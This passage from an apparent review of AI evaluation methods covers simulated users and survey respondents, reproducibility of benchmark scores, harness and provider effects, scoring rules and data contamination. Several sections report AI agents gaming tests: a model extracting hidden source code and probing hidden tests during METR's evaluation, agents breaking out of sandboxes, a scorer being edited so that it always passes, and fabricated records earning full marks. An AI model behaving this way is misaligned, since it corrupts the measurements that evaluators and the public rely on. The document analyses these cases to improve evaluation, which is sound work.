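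The first of these gaps is probably too large. Seshadri and colleagues classed a task as hardest when all five simulated runs failed, but a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some of the tasks classed as hardest would therefore have had higher success rates in a second round of simulation too. This kind of chance explains less of the drop from 60% to 39%, although three tasks per level is a small sample for either figure.

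More troubling, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Averaged across difficulty levels, simulated results differed from human results by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A company that tested only with the simulator would have had no sign that its agent served some customers worse. Differences among young adults in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were smaller and not statistically significant.

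Seshadri and colleagues also kept the agent the same and changed the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate across all 115 shopping tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Two companies using different simulators could therefore differ by this much on a leaderboard with identical agents.

Neither study used real customers. Participants played roles from written instructions, and a customer whose own parcel is missing may be less patient and better informed than someone playing that role. Even so, the comparisons are strong enough to show that a simulated success rate should not be used to predict success with people. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order.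 This is sensible, and the human results could also be used in the correction described above, with the simulator replacing the judge.

### Simulated respondents

Human trials are slow and expensive, so social scientists have a strong motive to simulate them. Researchers give a model a description of an invented person, the text that a participant would read and the possible answers, and the model answers as that person. They repeat this for many invented people in each condition, and the difference between the conditions' average answers is the predicted treatment effect.

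*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest favourable result. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects, and had GPT-4 simulate the answers. Its predictions correlated strongly with the actual effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was 0.85 in an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, which used slightly different data.

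Predicted effects can correlate highly with the real ones and still be the wrong size. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is twice the true value. According to *Der berechenbare Mensch*, an account of the study in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 overestimated effects by roughly a factor of two, as human forecasters also do. An error of this kind is tolerable when choosing between messages, but a trial whose sample size was calculated from the doubled effects would be about four times too small.

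Realistic answers do not guarantee accurate effects either. Suppose that average support for a policy is 60 without a message and 62 with it. A simulation that gives 57 and 65 misses each average by only three points, but it puts the message's effect at 8 points instead of 2. Li and Ji (2026) found this problem on a large scale in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used three small models, including GPT-4o-mini, to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 messages and exercises about climate change. On a 100-point scale, the models' individual answers were off by 24.3 to 26.1 points, nearly as accurate as ordinary regressions, which were off by 23.0 to 23.7. The models' estimates of treatment effects were off by 8.7 to 9.4 points, about twice the regressions' error of 4.3 to 4.4. The regressions were fitted to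 human answers, so they can't be used without human data, but they show that the models missed patterns that simple methods could find.

Researchers who tune a simulation usually check it against answers they already have, but tuning it to match those answers can make its estimates of treatment effects worse. When Li and Ji showed models examples of answers from similar people, the models predicted individual answers more accurately, but the error in the treatment effects grew in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For one model, the error on climate action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. They report that the models better matched the distribution of people's answers in studies left out of the training, but Li and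 Ji's finding is a reason to check the treatment effects separately.

Behaviour is harder to simulate than opinion. In the climate experiment, people's beliefs correlated only weakly with whether they acted on them (0.11), but in the simplest simulation with GPT-4o-mini the correlation was 0.39. Interactions are also hard to simulate, because an effect depends on a second factor such as age or ethnicity. *The AI interviewer* summarises work by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions. Individuals are even harder to simulate. In *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (2026), the journalist Sujata Gupta reports on a study in which "digital twins", simulations of particular people, did not reproduce those people's views.

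### Experiments the model may have read

A model that has read a published experiment could repeat its result without predicting anything. Researchers can check directly for this kind of data contamination by comparing the model's accuracy on experiments published before its training cutoff with its accuracy on experiments still unpublished then. If the model relied on memory, its accuracy should be lower on the second group.

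GPT-4's predictions of treatment effects in survey experiments were no less accurate when the results could not have been in its training data. In the earlier version of the study, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, compared with 0.85 overall. Ashokkumar and colleagues confirm that the correlation for unpublished experiments remained high in the final version. TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted average answers to newly written questionnaires before anyone had filled them in, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.85. That study tested predictions of answers rather than treatment effects, but GPT-4 could not have memorized the results.

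These checks rule out recall of the particular results, but they do not show how much the model depends on similar studies. An unpublished experiment on political messages may resemble dozens of published ones. Drawing on those is legitimate forecasting, since human experts do the same, but it will help less with a question that nobody has studied. GPT-4's successors may have been trained on the 2026 paper and the studies in its archive, so researchers need to test each new model on experiments more recent than its training data.

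The evidence is weaker for experiments outside surveys. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, and particular difficulty with those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. The experiments came from well-known economics literature, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the results were predicted or remembered. Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive contains 15 very large studies with 606 effects. Correlations there were lower than for the surveys, though comparable to those of pooled experts.

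### Pilots and replacements

The case for simulation is strongest before a trial begins. Suppose a health ministry has ten draft messages about vaccination and wants 300 people to read each one, plus 300 who read none. Testing all ten takes 3,300 people, but if the ministry uses a simulation to pick the three most promising, the trial needs 1,200. Ashokkumar and colleagues used their archives to assess simulation for this kind of selection, for pilot testing and for identifying earlier findings that need replication. Advocates also value speed. In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, the researcher Anthis argues that social science needs tools that can keep pace with technology and society.

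A pilot's mistakes are limited because people make the final judgment on the messages it selects, but a good message that the simulation ranks eighth never gets tested on people. The ministry could include one or two randomly chosen rejected messages in the trial. This would require 300 to 600 more participants and, over several trials, show how often the simulation discards a useful message.

Critics object to publishing simulated results as findings. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that a system can predict people's responses without understanding people. Josef Brüderl, a sociologist quoted by taz, fears that results from synthetic data will enter the next generation of synthetic data and progressively degrade it. Even *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a paper in favour of the method, reports low correlations for field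 experiments and for differences between demographic groups. The critics are right to oppose replacing people with simulations, because a simulation is most accurate where many similar experiments exist, which is where another experiment is least needed. The objection is stronger still for a human uplift study, because the outcome is behaviour and the control group would consist of language models simulating people who work without one.

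van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, recommend a middle course. They keep the human participants and use the model's predictions to make the estimate more precise, with methods that include prediction-powered inference, and they provide software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. The result stays valid even if the predictions are poor, but the savings may be modest. They depend on how well the model predicts each person's answer within a condition, not on how well it predicts the average effect. By the formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.3 between people's answers and the predictions would make 1,000 participants worth at most about 1,100. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 across treatment effects gives no indication of that figure, so researchers would need a small human pilot to estimate it before deciding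 how many participants to do without.

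## Why the same test gives different scores

A test result is of limited use if another team runs the same test and gets a different result. In April 2026, three large teams reported in *Nature* how often this happens in the social and behavioural sciences. Each team used a different method to recheck research published between 2009 and 2018.

The simplest check is to repeat the original calculation on the original data. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the data behind 600 papers. The published version reports that data were available for only 24%. The team could assess 143 papers, and got exactly the same figures for 53.6% of them and the same or similar figures for 73.5%. In the accepted manuscript, whose totals differ slightly, the team got the same or similar figures for 88% of papers with both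 data and code, but for only 38% of those whose dataset it had to rebuild from the original sources.

Aczel and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, kept the data the same but let other researchers choose the analysis. For each of 100 studies, at least five people independently reanalysed one claim. As mentioned earlier, 34% of the reanalyses came close to the original figure. Making the tolerance four times as wide raised this only to 57%. Only 2% of the reanalyses reversed the original effect.

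*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) tested 274 claims on data the original researchers had not used. The new result was statistically significant and in the original direction for 55.1% of claims and 49.3% of papers. Most of the new studies were large enough to detect effects of the size first reported, but the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. One reason is that journals mostly publish significant results, which favours studies where chance exaggerated the effect.

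The success rate also depended on what counted as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of it. The rate was 28.6% when the original effect had to fall within the new study's confidence interval, and 74.8% when the team pooled the old and new evidence. Even what counts as the same study can be unclear. A team repeating a 2009 experiment about President Obama has to decide whether to ask about Obama again or about the current president.

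People who run AI benchmarks face similar decisions. Even when the questions and stored answers are fixed, they still choose the instructions, the software around the model, the company that runs it and the scoring rule. The model's answers also vary by chance.

### Questions, chance and wording

Suppose a model takes a test of 200 questions. It has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 10% chance in the other half, so its expected score is 50%. The 200 questions are a sample of those the test's creators could have written, and another sample might contain more questions that the model is likely to answer correctly. The chance of success has a variance of 0.16 across questions, so the choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of √(0.16 ÷ 200), or 2.8 percentage points.

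Evaluators who use the same published benchmark avoid this source of disagreement if they run all of it. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of problems with the computing environment. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could have scored anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set.

Language models usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick a less likely one. The same model can therefore answer a question correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. In the example, the run-to-run variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 per question, which gives a standard error of 2.1 points over 200 questions. Two runs of the same test on the same model would differ by more than 5 points about one time in ten.

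*Beyond the Singular* (2025) argues for treating a benchmark score as an estimate and collecting several answers to each question. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, evaluators usually run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, between 8 and 32 times and average the results. Averaging eight runs would reduce the 2.1 points in the example to about 0.75.

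Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of AI companies, also compared four software libraries for running GPQA-Diamond. Each gave the model different instructions, and the default temperature ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%.

The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* attributes this range to the configuration but omits Epoch AI's warning that the differences were not statistically significant. Epoch AI saw about as much variation when it left the configuration unchanged. We would expect this from the earlier example, because the best and worst of six identical runs would typically be about 5 points apart.

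Prompt wording used to matter more, but Epoch thinks it now has little effect on reasoning models when the task is simple. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that imitated looking up background documents. It also found that the choice of prompt accounted for little of the variation compared with other sources. But three kinds of prompt are a small sample, and neither finding covers agents, whose instructions also explain which tools they have and when to use them.

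### Harness and provider

In agent tests, the harness has a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, because with about 500 tasks, the standard deviation of the difference between two scores from chance alone would be roughly 3 points at most.

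A harness can do the work that the benchmark is supposed to measure. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable source, removes duplicates and submits the rest. In the original version, the harness itself retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the records. Two leading models scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

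The team then gave these jobs to the models and compared the submitted records with the correct ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored between 0 and 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some models' scores also varied more between runs than others', which the averages don't show. GPT-4o came fifth on average but scored 0 in its worst run, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787.

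ComtradeBench is an extreme case because few harnesses do so much of the task. But Zhang and colleagues also tried the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark described earlier. Switching between them changed the same model's score by as much as 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also changed the models' ranking, so someone choosing between two models could pick a different one depending on the harness.

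Epoch AI recommends using a simple, standard harness to compare models, and leading commercial products such as Claude Code to find out how much a model can do. A standard harness may lower the score of a model that its developer trained to work with other tools. A harness tuned to each model avoids this problem, but the developer may also have tuned it to the benchmark.

Evaluators then need a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells access. The developer is often the only provider of a closed model, but many companies offer the same open model. The Decoder reports Epoch's results for the open model GLM-4.6 from 15 providers. The model scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with the best provider and below 40% with the worst.

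Much of this gap comes from failed requests. Some providers refused requests when they were busy, returned empty answers or cut long answers short. In this comparison, Epoch AI marked a question wrong if it still failed after three tries. For its public results, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. The comparison therefore overstates how inaccurate a careful evaluation would be, but a less careful evaluator might publish a score lowered by failed requests without noticing.

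Other faults produce no error message. An intermediary failed to pass one provider the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so the model performed equally well at all three levels. Epoch also found more problems with GLM-4.6 than with older models, because providers fix faults over the weeks after a release, which is also when evaluators are under most pressure to publish.

### What counts as a success

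Even when every question has a stored answer, scoring is not always mechanical, because agents can reach the right answer in ways the test's creators never intended. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. METR detected such cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

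METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, for the same model on the same tasks. The confidence interval around 11.3 hours excludes both other estimates because it accounts for the limited number of tasks but not for the choice of scoring rule.

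All three rules have a weakness. Counting a stolen answer as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the harness can also affect the score through the scoring rule.

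Scoring code can also reward the wrong thing. ComtradeBench originally compared the agent's submission with the agent's own description of it, not with the correct records. Zhang and colleagues submitted invented records with a consistent description and got 0.987, the same score as the correct records. An empty file with a tidy log got 0.648.

### Adding up the errors

Generalisability theory, a branch of psychometrics, estimates how much each source of variation contributes to a score and predicts how a different test design would change the total. For human examiners, it helps decide how many raters, questions and sittings to pay for. Applied to an AI benchmark, its basic formula is

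squared standard error = *V*(item) ÷ *n* + *V*(run) ÷ (*nk*) + *V*(configuration) ÷ *c*

where *n* is the number of items, *k* the number of runs per item across all configurations, and *c* the number of configurations. A configuration is one combination of prompt, harness and provider, and each *V* is the variance from that source.

In the earlier example, the item variance is 0.16 and the run variance is 0.09. Suppose also that scores vary across reasonable configurations with a standard deviation of 3 points, or 0.03. With 200 items, one run and one configuration, the squared standard error is 0.0008 + 0.00045 + 0.0009 = 0.00215, so the standard error is 4.6 points. The following table compares ways to spend five times as much on answers.

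| Design | Answers collected | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 items, one run, one configuration | 200 | 4.6 |
| 200 items, five runs, one configuration | 1,000 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 items, one run, one configuration | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 200 items, one run in each of five configurations | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 items, a random 200 in each of five configurations | 1,000 | 2.1 |

Repeating the test in the same configuration hardly reduces the error. Adding items reduces it more, but even a million items could not bring it below 3 points with a single configuration. Using five configurations reduces the error slightly more than using five times as many items, and it doesn't require writing 800 new questions. If those questions already exist, it is best to spread them over the configurations.

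The formula assumes that the evaluator wants to know how the model performs across reasonable configurations. A company that has already chosen its harness and provider can ignore the configuration term, because it only needs the score for that combination. The formula also assumes that a change of configuration helps or hurts equally on every item, but a new harness may help with long tasks and make no difference to short ones.

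*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot to find out which sources of variation matter before running the full test. It warns that the results depend on which prompts and judges the pilot includes. The pilot also needs to be large enough. In the running example, with 40 items and one run, chance alone would move each configuration's score by 4.7 points, which would hide a 3-point spread between configurations but not a 15-point harness effect.

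When evaluators compare two models on the same items in the same configuration, anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out, leaving the tendency of a configuration or judge to favour one model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies generalisability theory to benchmarks scored by model judges and concludes that this error can be reduced by adding judges but not by adding items. Suppose each judge's bias towards or against each model is independent and has a standard deviation of 2 points. With one judge, the difference between two models then has a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however long the test. Averaging the scores of four judges halves that minimum.

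A developer who tests several configurations can also publish only the best result, much as journals favour significant findings. In the example, trying five configurations once each and reporting the highest score would add about 4 points on average. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA-Diamond scores with its own runs and found close agreement for most of them, which suggests that systematic exaggeration is rare on that benchmark. But GPQA-Diamond is simple to run, so this agreement is weak evidence about agent benchmarks, where developers have more configurations to choose from.

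### When other teams repeat the work

A later team may be unable to test the same model because companies update and withdraw commercial models, which also disrupts trials with people. Published reports often don't identify the version tested. In the public records behind *Evaluation Cards*, the same model can appear as "gpt-4", "OpenAI GPT-4" or "gpt-4-0613", and only the last label identifies a dated version.

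*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat published work under these conditions. The researchers started with 85 articles about language models from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI's models and came with research materials such as code or data, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The team could not fully reproduce the results of any of the five. Two seemed partly reproducible, and three did not seem reproducible at all.

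This record is not quite comparable with the social scientists', although it looks much worse. Miske and colleagues recalculated results from stored data, whereas running a commercial model again produces new data. Some disagreement is inevitable because the answers vary by chance and the model may have changed. Five studies are also too few to estimate a rate. The finding that 13 of the 18 could not be run is more solid, because variation in the model can't explain missing or broken materials.

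A second team seldom tries to reproduce ordinary benchmark results. *Evaluation Cards* collected about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs. In 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where the records allowed a comparison between organisations on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

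That share overstates the problem, because the threshold doesn't allow for chance. If the threshold means 5 points, two identical runs of the 200-question test would cross it about one time in ten, and shorter tests would cross it more often. But chance alone could not produce a rate of one in two on tests of that length, so differences in set-up probably explain many of the cases.

A second party may also depend on the developer. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol before publication under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

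### Remedies, and how far people follow them

Researchers preregister a study by publishing the plan before they collect the data, which stops them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards. An AI evaluator could preregister the harness, the number of runs and how cheating will be handled. Hardly anyone seems to do this for benchmarks. In the records that *Evaluation Cards* collected, the field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for every benchmark.

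Preregistration does not protect against a bad measure. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a stress test of ComtradeBench, and their prediction held under the scoring rule they had named. The effect disappeared when they scored the same runs against the correct records. Registering a main rule and also reporting the alternatives, as METR did with its three time horizons, would have been more informative than following the plan alone.

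Archived versions would let later teams test the same model. Anyone can store a copy of an open model, and evaluators who run it on their own computers also avoid faults introduced by providers. Epoch AI notes that the hardware setup still has a small effect. Only the developer can keep an old version of a closed model available, and keeping it running costs money. If the model is no longer available, an outside team can at best study the records of the original test.

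Reporting standards aim to make those records complete. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society helped to develop, recommends that developers report the exact model version, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and results under alternative conditions. It gives the example of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark of laboratory knowledge that OpenAI turned into a test with open-ended questions. The new version is harder and more realistic, but a reader who sees only the benchmark's name would not know that the scores are not comparable with those on the original. Where details could help an attacker, the standard lets developers show them to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report.

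In *Eval Factsheets*, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) offer a 27-question form for any kind of AI evaluation, covering who created it, what it measures, its data, its procedure and its reliability. They completed the form for three well-known tests, including MT-Bench. This shows that one form can describe very different tests, but not whether busy developers will fill it in. *Evaluation Cards* argues that this is unlikely, since few people used earlier documentation of this kind. It therefore presents software that collects the information from existing public sources and shows what is missing.

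Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test. The temperature was missing in 93.9% of cases and the limit on answer length in 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the limits on the agent's run and the plan for evaluating it were always missing. On 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the outside evaluators supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

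Some of these gaps may come from how the data was collected. A developer might state the temperature in a long report while the leaderboard that the software reads shows only the score. The average of 16.6% for outsiders suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, unless leaderboards treat developers' results differently. The list of required settings is also short and omits details such as the hardware, so a complete entry would not guarantee that another team could repeat the test exactly.

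Full logs of prompts, answers and tool use are more useful than a list of settings, because other teams can apply a new scoring rule to them without running the model again. With GPT-5.6 Sol's logs, for example, critics could decide which attempts counted as cheating and recalculate the time horizon, even after OpenAI had withdrawn the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that, for closed models, reproducibility depends on logs, prompts and similar records.

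Miske and colleagues reproduced social science results far more often when they had the original data and code, and papers from journals that required data sharing were more reproducible than others. Such journals may also attract more careful researchers, so the requirement may explain only part of the difference. Sharing also exposes mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines* cites research that found serious coding errors in about a quarter of articles in fields that require data and code sharing. AI evaluators have an additional reason to hesitate to share, because publishing a full log could put the test questions it contains into the next model's training data.

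## How test material reaches an AI system, and what it does to scores

Data contamination makes an AI system's score ambiguous, as a leaked answer key does to an exam mark. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) describes two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. Their marks do not show which of them knows the subject.

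A leak usually does more damage in AI testing than in human exams. A stolen exam paper helps the candidates who saw it, for one sitting, and only as far as they remember it. When an AI company trains a model on test items, every copy of that model has the same advantage, and the company may use the same text to train the next model. Exam boards also write new papers each year, while AI researchers keep using the same items to compare new models with old ones.

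Test material can enter training data without anyone cheating, because developers copy web pages in bulk. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that new benchmarks soon spread to other repositories, discussion forums and derived datasets, so a developer who filters out the original may still train on a copy. An exam board can question candidates about a suspected leak, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it is often infeasible to find out whether an AI model's training data contained a particular item, because the collections are enormous or secret.

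Whether earlier exposure to material counts as contamination depends on the ability the test is meant to measure. A lawyer, for example, is supposed to have read the statutes before a professional exam. Similarly, if a model learned about drug interactions from a pharmacology textbook, its score on a test of that knowledge is legitimate. But if the test is meant to measure diagnostic reasoning and the model merely recalls a published case, the score is misleading.

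### Five routes to the answer

Angulo and colleagues distinguish five ways that information about an answer can reach a system. Four involve the training data, and the fifth occurs during the test.

Test material reaches an AI system most directly when the training text includes the benchmark's questions and answers, whether verbatim, translated or paraphrased. Angulo and colleagues cite work by Yang and others in which a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that developers adjust in training) reached the level of GPT-4 after training on reworded test items. A filter that looks for matching strings of words would have missed those items.

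A model can learn a test's answers from the documents the test was based on, even if the questions never leak. Suppose geneticists write a private test from published case reports. A model trained on those reports may recall which gene caused a patient's symptoms instead of working it out. This problem is hard to avoid in medicine and law, where test writers usually need public evidence to establish the right answer.

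In a test of prediction, the outcome may have become known before the model's training ended. Suppose a question asks which gene causes a disease, given only the evidence available in 2020. If researchers identified the gene in 2022 and the training text runs to 2024, the model can reproduce the discovery instead of predicting it. Searching the training text for the question's wording would not reveal the problem if the question was written after training ended. The same problem arises when a model simulates survey respondents and its training text may include the results of the experiment.

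A familiar pattern can raise a model's score even when the item, its source and its outcome are all new. Angulo and colleagues cite research by Mirzadeh and others in which models did well on newly written word problems but often failed once the researchers changed names or numbers or added an irrelevant clause. This route is the hardest to define, because people also learn mathematics by recognising types of problem. Angulo and colleagues suggest that evaluators choose a set of harmless changes in advance and publish the scores on both the original and changed versions. A drop larger than chance would be evidence, though not proof, that the model relied on the pattern.

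Finally, a system that can open files or search the web may find the answer during the test. In a test that asks an agent to fix a bug, the computer may hold the project's full history, including the later change that fixed it. Angulo and colleagues cite research by Gupta, Chaturvedi and others in which agents scored lower once they could no longer see such changes. An agent might also break out of its sandbox, the computing environment meant to contain it, to reach an answer stored elsewhere. Whether any of this happens depends on what a system does in a particular run, so a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out when they publish.

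Keeping a test private closes only the first of the five routes. This is the scheme's most useful point, and it holds whether or not five is the right number of categories. The scheme comes from a single preprint, published in August 2026, and its one independent check gave modest results. Two people who had no part in designing the scheme read model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations, and recorded how fully each document covered eight matters, including precautions against each of the five routes. On the 29 documents in the main comparison, their agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight matters, where 1 is perfect.

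The lowest agreement values overstate how much the two readers disagreed. Hardly any document mentioned precautions against leaked source material or familiar patterns, and the statistic can fall to zero when nearly all their answers are the same, even if the readers mostly agree. The readers did disagree about answers found during a test, often over whether that route applied at all. The exercise tested only whether people can use the categories to read reports, not whether the categories cover every case of contamination. None of the 38 documents in the final count dealt with all five routes.

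All five routes concern what a system knows about the answer. Faulty scoring is a different problem, because it gives the wrong mark whatever the system has seen. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used harness accepted only about 70% of a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions, and they helped the harness's developers correct the error. A system can also manipulate the scorer, for example by editing the program that checks its work so that it always passes.

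Angulo and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which the system learns something about the answer, from manipulation, in which it changes what the scorer does with an answer it already had. In the METR tests described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted source code that revealed an expected answer. METR counted this as cheating, but by Angulo and colleagues' definition it was contamination. The two problems need different remedies, since repairing a faulty scorer does not remove an answer from the computer's disk, nor does disconnecting the computer from the internet repair the scorer.

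### Tests that have been in print for decades

Tests borrowed from psychology and education are especially likely to appear in training data because they are old and widely discussed. In the Sally-Anne task, a classic test of whether children understand that other people can hold false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. For decades, textbooks, lecture notes and websites have repeated the story along with the correct answer and the reason for it. A model that answers "in the basket" may be able to keep track of what people believe, or it may be repeating an answer from its training data.

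Psychologists often publish a questionnaire's full list of statements and its scoring key so that colleagues can reuse them and compare results. Questions from professional exams spread because candidates want to practise. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that questions from MedQA and MedMCQA, two benchmarks drawn from medical exams, circulate on exam-preparation sites, forums and social platforms.

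Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested how well 21 models could reproduce four published questionnaires on personality, values, morality and "dark" traits such as narcissism. The models did poorly when asked to reproduce a statement from the questionnaire's name and the item's number. Their versions had an average similarity to the originals of 0.31, where 1 would be the same meaning, which is about what a definition of the trait that the statement measures would score (0.32). GPT-5 reached 0.56. When the researchers hid the most important word of a statement, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time.

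The models were much better at using the questionnaires. They scored an average of 0.94 out of 1 when matching statements to traits, while guessing would score about 0.2 on the personality questionnaire. The researchers also asked for answers that would produce a particular score, including on reversed items. GPT-5 missed its targets by an average of 0.10 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.73 for random answers.

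Han and colleagues are too broad in treating all these results as signs of contamination. Someone who has never seen a personality questionnaire can tell that "talkative" has to do with extraversion. The missing-word test is better evidence of exposure, although a good guesser would get some of the words too. The results do show that leading models can produce almost any profile on request. Han and colleagues did not test whether exposure changes a model's answers when nobody asks for a particular score.

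The effect of earlier exposure to a personality questionnaire would be difficult to recognise, because the questionnaire has no right answers. Exposure could pull a model's answers towards the profile that psychologists describe as normal or desirable, which might raise some scores and lower others. On tests with right answers, a leak normally raises the score, and evaluators can at least list what they would need to know to calculate the increase.

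### How much a leak adds

If a share *c* of the items leaked, and a system scores *L* on those and *U* on the rest, then

reported score = *c* × *L* + (1 − *c*) × *U*

If 20% of a test's items leaked and a system scores 90% on them and 50% on the rest, its overall score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%. It would rank above an uncontaminated system that scores 55%, although it scores only 50% on questions it has not seen.

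The leak added *c* × (*L* − *L*₀) points, where *L*₀ is the score the system would have had on the leaked items without the leak. This equals 8 points only if the leaked items are as difficult as the others, and items that many people copy and discuss may be easier.

| Score on leaked items without the leak (*L*₀) | True score on the whole test | Points added by the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 8 |
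| 70% | 54% | 4 |
| 90% | 58% | 0 |

Every row has the same reported score, 58%, and the same 40-point gap between leaked and other items. Evaluators cannot observe *L*₀ for a finished model, so the share of leaked items is a poor guide to how much leakage inflated the score. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite studies that found contamination of up to 45% on common benchmarks, and the developers of GPT-3 flagged more than 90% of the examples in some tests, but neither figure measures that inflation.

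One substitute for *L*₀ is the score on a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible. In 2024, Zhang and others made such a test for GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics. According to Al-Lawati and colleagues, accuracy on the new, unpublished version was up to 13% lower for popular model families such as Mistral. That figure is the largest fall, not the typical one. The comparison also depends on how well the researchers matched the difficulty, because even an uncontaminated model will do worse if the new problems are slightly harder.

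### Experiments that expose models on purpose

Researchers can measure both *L* and *L*₀ if they control the exposure. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 groups of programming tasks, each with four possible answers. The right answer depended on an arbitrary pairing between a code and a value. The pairings appeared nowhere else and nobody could work them out, so a model without exposure could only guess, with a 25% chance of being right.

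Singh then gave each model two alternative adapters, small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. One adapter learned the pairings for half of the tasks, and the other learned those for the other half. Each task therefore had a score with exposure and a score without it, at the same difficulty. The exposure was heavy, because the training data repeated each pairing 32 times in each of two formats.

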